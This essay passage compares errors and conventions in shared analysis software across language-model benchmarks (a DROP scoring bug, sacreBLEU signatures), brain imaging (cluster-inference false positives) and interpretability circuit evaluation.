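An error in shared code can also affect everyone who uses it. Hugging Face's leaderboard included DROP, a test of reading and simple arithmetic. In a discussion of Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user pointed out that Mistral 7B had correctly answered 10 to the first question and then kept generating text. The scoring code evaluated the entire text instead of just the 10. The leaderboard's staff replied that they had found other faults in the scoring too. Using one program made the models' DROP scores consistent, but a model could lose points for continuing to write after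 a correct answer.

### When common software helps

These cases differ in whether the shared choice has a right answer. BLEU needs some way of splitting text, and several would work, so a common tool removed variation that had nothing to do with translation quality. In cluster inference, the 5% is a claim about how often an analysis will report an effect that isn't there, and that claim can be wrong. If every laboratory had switched to FSL and kept its default threshold, their results would have become easier to compare, but more of them would have been false.

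Both fields have had errors in shared code as well as choices that are only conventions. In language technology, the shared code handled the DROP benchmark incorrectly. Brain imaging has harmless conventions, such as the rule for which voxels count as neighbours. By default, AFNI requires two voxels to share a face, while SPM also accepts a shared edge, and FSL accepts a shared face, edge or corner. Cox and colleagues expect this to make little difference to false positives as long as each package applies its own definition throughout.

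Some analysis choices need to be both consistent between teams and suitable for the question. Two teams comparing the faithfulness of circuits have to average in the same order, and a printed signature like sacreBLEU's would show whether they did. But a signature that records zero ablation can't show that zeros were a suitable choice.

Eklund and colleagues could count errors because they knew there was nothing to find. Interpretability researchers know the right answer only in special cases, such as the tiny compiled models that Miller and colleagues used. The nearest equivalent to a resting brain may be a network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues got a perfect score on such a network for an algorithm it couldn't perform. Researchers could run each library's standard circuit search on many untrained networks and count how often it returns a convincing circuit.

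Even resting brains were an imperfect test. In one dataset, signals from a large vein happened to follow the imaginary tasks in several people, which produced false positives until Eklund and colleagues cleaned the data. A test on untrained networks could also mislead, because their activations may look quite unlike those of a trained model. It would catch only reports of circuits that don't exist, while most disputes are about how to describe a circuit in a model that can do the task.

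If software is set to a 5% false-positive rate but produces 30%, the result is wrong whatever the research question. But CircuitKIT's two very different scores for one IOI circuit may both be correct, because they come from different ablations. Researchers can't calculate an error rate for such scores until they decide what a correct score would be.
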